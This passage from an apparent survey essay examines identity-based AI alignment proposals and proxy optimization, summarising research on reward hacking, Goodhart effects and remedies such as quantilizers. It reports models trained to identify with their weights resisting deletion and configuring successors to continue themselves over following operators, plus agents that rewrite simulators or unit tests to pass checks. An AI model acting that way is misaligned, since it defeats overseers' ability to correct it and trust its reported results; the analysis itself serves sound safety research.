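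Hendrycks describes the numbers as illustrative and the inputs as informed guesses. He replies that strangers matter collectively, because a policy can affect millions of them, and that people have further reasons to uphold norms against cruelty. But 0.7% of an agent's concern is very little for eight billion people. That weight also protects them only from suffering, because if they died painlessly, the credit would pass to others who share their language and biology, and the total would hardly change.

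An AI might have less in common with some humans than the table suggests. It would share language and culture with most adults, because it learned from their writing, but it has no human biology. A newborn has no language and no history with the AI, so the newborn's connectedness to it could be close to 0 unless the parents had close ties to the AI and the AI cared about the baby for their sake.

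### Whose pattern?

All of these numbers depend on what counts as part of the pattern. Entropy alone is a poor guide because it counts noise, so Hendrycks suggests using effective complexity, which measures only a system's regularities. Someone then has to decide which features are regularities that matter.

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues that there is no good way to decide which traits belong to the pattern. If physical traits do, people should care slightly more about those with a similarly shaped esophagus. Restricting the pattern to psychological traits requires a clear line between the physical and the psychological, and still favours people who happen to have the same favourite colour. Hendrycks replies that traits such as race make a negligible difference to how much people should care about someone, but the critic thinks they should make none.

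For AIs, it is unclear even which object has the pattern. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares them to Pando, a Utah grove of about 47,000 genetically identical trees that share one root system. Whether Pando is one individual or thousands depends on why someone is asking. "The AI" might be a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, a family of models, a character that could move to a different model, or even all similar AIs. Kulveit recommends checking whether a conclusion about AI safety holds under each of these definitions.

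Identity engineering fails under some of them. Suppose an AI and its user both remember their whole shared history. If the pattern is that history alone, the user's connectedness is 0.5. If the history is only a tenth of the pattern, the model's weights are the rest, and a thousand instances run on those weights, the user's connectedness is 0.05. That is more than fifty times the connectedness of any other instance, but the other instances together have about 0.9. If the pattern belongs to the model as a whole, and the same tenth contains the histories of a thousand users, each user's connectedness is 0.00005.

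Kulveit also doubts that anyone can rely on AIs to oppose one another. He compares this to staging a sword fight between your own two hands with a toothpick in each, which is hard to make a real contest because you know too much about what each hand will do. Hendrycks relies on AIs with ties to different people to defend those people against other AIs. If these AIs are copies of the same model, they may have stronger ties to one another than to the people.

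Developers can at least influence what an AI identifies with. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five language models on statements about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or values. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of those weights. They accepted shutdown in 74% of responses if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% if an unrelated system would.

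A few plain statements changed what the models chose to preserve, which is encouraging for identity engineering, but the side effects are less encouraging. Models that identified with their weights approved making a copy of themselves that was useless for the task in 53% of responses, compared with 15% for the untrained models. When asked to configure a successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% before training. In most of these cases, they chose this over having the successor follow its human operator.

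Hao and Ho tested models with multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, so the models might act differently with real control. None of the five identities included a person. An experiment closer to Hendrycks's proposal would train a model to regard its history with a user as part of itself, then test whether it protected the user or only the records.

### Who measures wellbeing?

The formula uses connectedness to weight each being's wellbeing, but the wellbeing values must come from elsewhere. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews one possible source for AIs, a study by Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks. They try to measure the felt quality of a model's experiences, as distinct from what it prefers, but remain agnostic about whether the model experiences anything. They describe their results as evidence of "functional" pleasure and pain.

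Eigenism depends on whether an AI is sentient, which remains an open question, because an AI that feels nothing has a connectedness of 0. In the table, a companion AI counts for more than three best friends if it is sentient and for nothing if it is not. Eigenism also requires measuring human and AI wellbeing on the same scale. If that scale overstates how happy the AI is, people will appear to be below average, and the AI's total would rise if they were gone.

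## What happens to a measure when an AI optimizes it

Eigenism gives an AI a reason to remove people who are less happy than average. Other measures reward frozen brains, rings of logic gates or switchboards that do nothing. These results are related, because much of what an AI would build depends on how a measure's highest possible score grows with the size of the system.

### What a maximizer builds

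Suppose an AI has R units of resources, such as atoms, and wants the highest total score. Let f(n) be the best score that any system of n units can reach. If the AI builds R/n systems of that size, the total is

(R/n) × f(n) = R × f(n)/n.

R is fixed, so the AI chooses the size with the highest score per unit, f(n)/n.

If f grows faster than n, the AI puts everything into one system. With f(n) = n² and 1,000 units, a single system scores 1,000,000, while ten systems of 100 units score 100,000 in total. Integrated information (Φ) does this in the exclusive-or ring, growing much faster than the number of gates.

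If a unit's score f grows more slowly than its size n, the AI builds many small units instead of a few large ones. Suppose it can divide 1,200 options among any number of beings, and a being with n options scores log₂ n bits. One being with all the options scores 10.2 bits, while 400 beings with three options each score 634 bits in total. If f is proportional to n, as it is for the information a frozen disk carries forward, the size of the units doesn't affect the total, and the AI looks for the densest memory. In Krakauer's theory, the AI could also raise the score by letting the boundary grow, without building anything.

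The AI builds people only if f(n)/n peaks at the size of a person and nothing else of that size scores higher. A designer could contrive the first condition. If the best score for n kilograms of matter is √(n − 35), and zero below 35 kilograms, the score per kilogram peaks at 70. But this formula has an adult's weight built in and gives every small child a score of zero. The second condition is harder to meet, because there are vastly more ways to arrange 70 kilograms of matter than there are possible people. If someone already alive scores 100 and the best use of the same atoms scores 101, the AI can raise the total score by replacing them, unless the conversion itself lowers the total by more than it adds.

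This derivation assumes that the AI maximizes the sum of the scores and can divide its resources freely. Heat and the speed of light would limit very large systems, so the real peak might be at the size of a building or a planet. If only the highest single score counts, the AI builds one large system whenever f rises with size at all. If the average counts, it keeps the best scorers, however few, and removes everyone else.

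### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Nobody knows f for most measures, but there are general results about proxies, which are scores that stand in for something else. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

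The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the AI may choose any policy within some small range of action probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all of them exactly as the true goal does. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often each state and action occur together. If two such sums both vary, and no change within a region that has volume raises one while lowering the other, they must rank all policies the same way. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal policies does not help, because those policies also fill such a region.

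Empowerment has a value in each state, so the theorem applies to an AI that receives it as a reward. Unless empowerment ranks all policies the same way human values do, some change of policy increases empowerment but makes things worse by human values. The theorem does not cover scores that depend on the probabilities of whole histories, such as Krakauer's.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for them as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, a condition that the original proof overlooked and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. The definition of unhackability is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value does little harm, because an AI learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. A hackable proxy also won't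 necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, which counts optimizing a proxy as hacking only if it leaves people worse off than some ordinary baseline policy would.

### What the formula leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that optimizes a proxy for what people want. The world has several attributes that people want more of, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the rest. If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that raises the proxy.

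One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Each attribute starts at 5 and can't fall below 0, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. A recommender that maximizes the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality raises both to 7.07 and drives the other two to 0, so the total of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

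A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the result depends heavily on this proviso. Suppose true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total of 4.25 is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, and so a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Neth also notes that the theorem's conditions exclude any true value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail badly in those cases too.

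Neth's objection is right, but it gives little reassurance about formulas that ignore pain. Pain can get very bad, and preventing it often takes resources that an AI could use to raise its score.

A proxy that increases with everything people care about can still fail if it weighs those things differently than people do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. In general, if one attribute can rise only at another's expense, some weighting leads to the worst of the efficient trade-offs. Weighing the three quantities that Barrett and colleagues suggest would carry the same risk.

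Cross and colleagues also prove that if the possible states of the world form a continuum, a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still be catastrophic. Their proxy equals the true values except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state, which a strong enough optimizer finds. They concede that this proxy is unnatural, and that they show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

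Empowerment rewards a means, and even a small reward for a means can keep an agent from pursuing its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal with reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever.

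### How many bits a safe target needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information about human values an objective must contain before a highly capable AI can safely maximize it. Their lower bound is

I(true values; objective) ≥ D / p.

Each outcome has an average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. D increases with the gap between the safety threshold and the score an AI would get by optimizing an unrelated objective. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, optimizing an unrelated objective scores about 0.01, and p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits.

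A formula that fits on a page contains perhaps 25,000 bits, and few of them concern human values. Such formulas were attractive because they need not mention humans, but this also makes them worse targets for an AI to optimize. Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot, which falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent one that maximizes a randomly chosen function of its camera images and is dangerous because it is competent.

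The bound depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which makes human values incompressible by definition. A second version lets outcomes within a cluster share a value, but still treats the clusters as unrelated. But someone who learns that people hate being burned can guess that they also hate being scalded. The true requirement could therefore be far below 2.3 million bits, though it is probably still more than a formula devised for physics or biology supplies.

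### Errors in the tail

A measure can be right on average and still fail when an AI selects for extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error, and studies the average V among options whose U exceeds a threshold t. When V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed (extreme errors are not very rare), and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V falls back to what it was without selection as t rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Under the same independence assumption, if extreme errors are rare enough and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

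Integrated information probably has heavy-tailed errors as a measure of moral worth. If someone wires up 40 three-input gates at random, the chance of getting the exclusive-or ring is about 10⁻²⁸⁹ or a little higher. The ring's Φ exceeds 10⁴⁶ when every gate is on. If the errors had light tails, the chance of a score that high would be roughly e^(−10⁴⁶), which is far smaller.

In practice the error and the true value are rarely independent. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing such models too hard makes answers worse, which they attribute to dependence. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but is large only when V is between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come from mediocre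 options. (They put the limit of V at 0. It should be 1, but in either case further selection stops helping.)

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal. If the goal has three times the error's variance and the two are uncorrelated, three-quarters of each gain in the score is a gain in the goal. But they also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low, and in that case selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this decline faster. An overseer therefore needs to know how the errors relate to the goal as well as how large they get.

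### Gaming the quantity and gaming the reading

An AI can game the quantity itself, by building something that really does score highly, or game the reading, by corrupting the sensor, estimator or model that reports the score. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that does both while managing a power grid. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which actually reduces the number of outages, and it rewrites the simulator to keep passing simulated safety tests. Both changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

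Skalse and colleagues think the boundary between the two is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering. The distinction still matters to an overseer, because better instruments help against a false reading but not against a ring of gates that really has a high Φ.

Even if a measure has a mathematically exact definition, an AI could still produce a bad arrangement of matter that scores well, or tamper with the measuring equipment. The definition assigns a number to each arrangement but doesn't establish that the highest-scoring one is good. Exactness may even make the measure easier to game, because an AI can prove which designs score well, as the language models that wrote Mayeux's proofs did. To tamper with the measurement, an AI could replay a healthy person's brain recording through the electrodes attached to a patient. It could also make a compressor overestimate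 complexity by giving it encrypted zeros, and Chaitin's theorem rules out relying on a proof of complexity instead.

For viability or Doubrovinski's replacements, the overseer would have to rely on a simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the available policies fill a region, then, apart from degenerate cases, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one will reverse the order of some pair. Here even a small finite set of policies gives no general guarantee against reversals. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which errors above a chosen size cannot occur, so short plans are safer.

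Developers could try to make the AI care about the quantity itself, so that it gains nothing from a false reading and wants accurate sensors. But they train it by rewarding readings, which favours an AI that cares about the readings whenever they differ from the quantity. Even an AI that did care about the quantity could still game it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove under five assumptions that an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation does not cover. They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and twenty in 190, while the budget for checking them grows much more slowly. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, agents switch from gaming the evaluation to degrading it.

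Researchers have found evidence of both kinds of gaming. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Those agents were much simpler than current ones. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhong and colleagues on agents that modified unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) to improve their benchmark scores.

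### Remedies and their prices

If the measure only identifies whom the AI protects, the argument about f(n)/n no longer applies, but the AI may still have an incentive to change who qualifies. Freezing the list of protected individuals at the start, as PreDCA does, would leave out everyone born later.

Under a constraint, anything left out of both the constraint and the AI's proxy goal can still fall to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule, under which the AI must hold every omitted attribute constant. Gains on the proxy are then real gains, and nobody has to specify how the omitted attributes trade off. But the AI has to know what those attributes are, and it may not improve them. Alternatively, people could update the proxy at regular intervals. In their model this works if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and does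 not interfere with the updates.

Designers could also limit how hard the AI optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the plans a careful person might make, instead of taking the best action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, under which no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If one plan in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000, however flawed the measure is.

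That guarantee is valuable because it holds even if nobody understands the measure's errors. But an AI that takes 10,000 such decisions at the maximum risk has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. It also performs only about as well as someone who drafts a hundred ordinary plans and picks the best. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very small q may bring no benefit. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted distribution comes from. Human plans are a natural source for everyday tasks, but few exist for running a civilization.

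A common alternative is to penalize the AI for departing from a baseline policy, usually by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, this can fail even under a severe penalty, because an AI can greatly raise its average score by very rarely doing something with an extremely high score. Marklund and colleagues are more optimistic about AIs with limited capability, proving that even an objective with very little information about human values can improve on the starting point if the AI optimizes it gently enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, under fairly general conditions, there is at most one point at which more optimization turns from helpful to harmful. Using either result to find that point still requires an independent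 way to judge how well people are doing.

Requiring several measures to agree makes them harder to game if their flaws differ. The frozen disk passes Krakauer's test but fails integrated information, while the motionless ring might pass both and fail empowerment. Majka and El-Mhamdi call combining metrics a promising direction for future work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Ramé and colleagues that averages the parameters of several reward models and reduced hacking in tests. But requiring every measure to agree also excludes people. If a person passes each of five tests 90% of the time and the errors are independent, they pass all five only 59% of the time. A sleeping person could fail integrated information, goal-directedness and empowerment at once. Accepting anything that passes a single test would avoid this, but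 it would also include the disk.

Finally, the AI could remain uncertain about which measure is right. In an assistance game, its success depends on a human goal that it does not know, so it has a reason to ask questions and no reason to deceive people about that goal. Another approach trains the AI to do well under the least favourable of several plausible proxies. Both approaches make the AI more cautious, but it misses opportunities when the worst case is unlikely. They also work only if the possibilities it considers include one close to the truth. An AI that divided its confidence among integrated information, viability and empowerment would be certain that pain doesn't matter in itself, because none of them measures it. Its designers would have to add a hypothesis about welfare and let the AI learn from people how much weight to give it.
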